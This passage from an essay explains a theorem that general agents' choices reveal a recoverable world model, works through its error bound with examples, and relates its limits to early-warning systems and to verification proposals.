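Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a similar result for agents that can reach many different goals. A goal may be a sequence of up to n smaller goals. The agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent, where δ is its failure rate. If p is the probability that an action leads from one state to another, an observer can recover it from the agent's choices with an error of at most

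√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The observer gives the agent a series of either-or goals. Suppose pressing a button sometimes turns on a light. For each value of k, the agent can try to make the light come on at most k times in 100 presses, or more than k times, and its first action shows which it has chosen. If its choice changes when k reaches about 30, the probability that a press turns on the light is about 30 per cent.

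If n is 101 and δ is 10 per cent, the formula gives an error of up to 7.5 percentage points for an event with a probability of 50 per cent. For an event with a probability of 1 per cent, the error is up to 1.5 points, which is more than the probability itself, so the theorem doesn't require the agent to know that this event can happen. This limit is serious for anyone worried about rare false alarms, because for an event with a probability of one in a million, n would have to be about nine million to guarantee an error of no more than half that probability.

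Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 possible actions. It recovered the probabilities with a low average error even though the agents failed completely at some goals. However, the paper proves that an agent that pursues only immediate results can be perfect without its choices revealing anything about these probabilities.

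This theorem assumes that the agent observes the whole state of its environment and can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities never change. A warning system meets none of these conditions. The radar could not show what an echo came from, nobody can undo a missile launch, and conditions in a crisis differ from those in peacetime. *General agents contain world models* is about new tasks, and it notes that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge. Later work relaxes some conditions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses agents that observe only part of their environment, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a version of the causal theorem for decisions that affect the world.

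Both theorems show that an agent's behaviour contains enough information for someone else to reconstruct a model of the world, but not that the agent consults that model as a planner consults a map. They also take a set of states or variables as given, whereas Smith thought that dividing the world into such things was the harder task.

The theorems still support part of the 1985 argument, since a system can't become generally capable without some model of its surroundings, whoever or whatever builds that model. Richens and colleagues add that the openness and unpredictability of the real world limit how accurate the model can be. When an agent can't learn an adequate model in advance, they expect it to need further learning while in use. Thompson objected to systems that could not learn from their mistakes in this way.

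Extracting a learned model could help with the proofs that Dalrymple and colleagues want, because people could inspect the model and a verifier could use it. But people would still have to check the model against the world. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that a model needs to capture only the properties relevant to its purpose. At Thule, the engineers had misjudged which properties were relevant.
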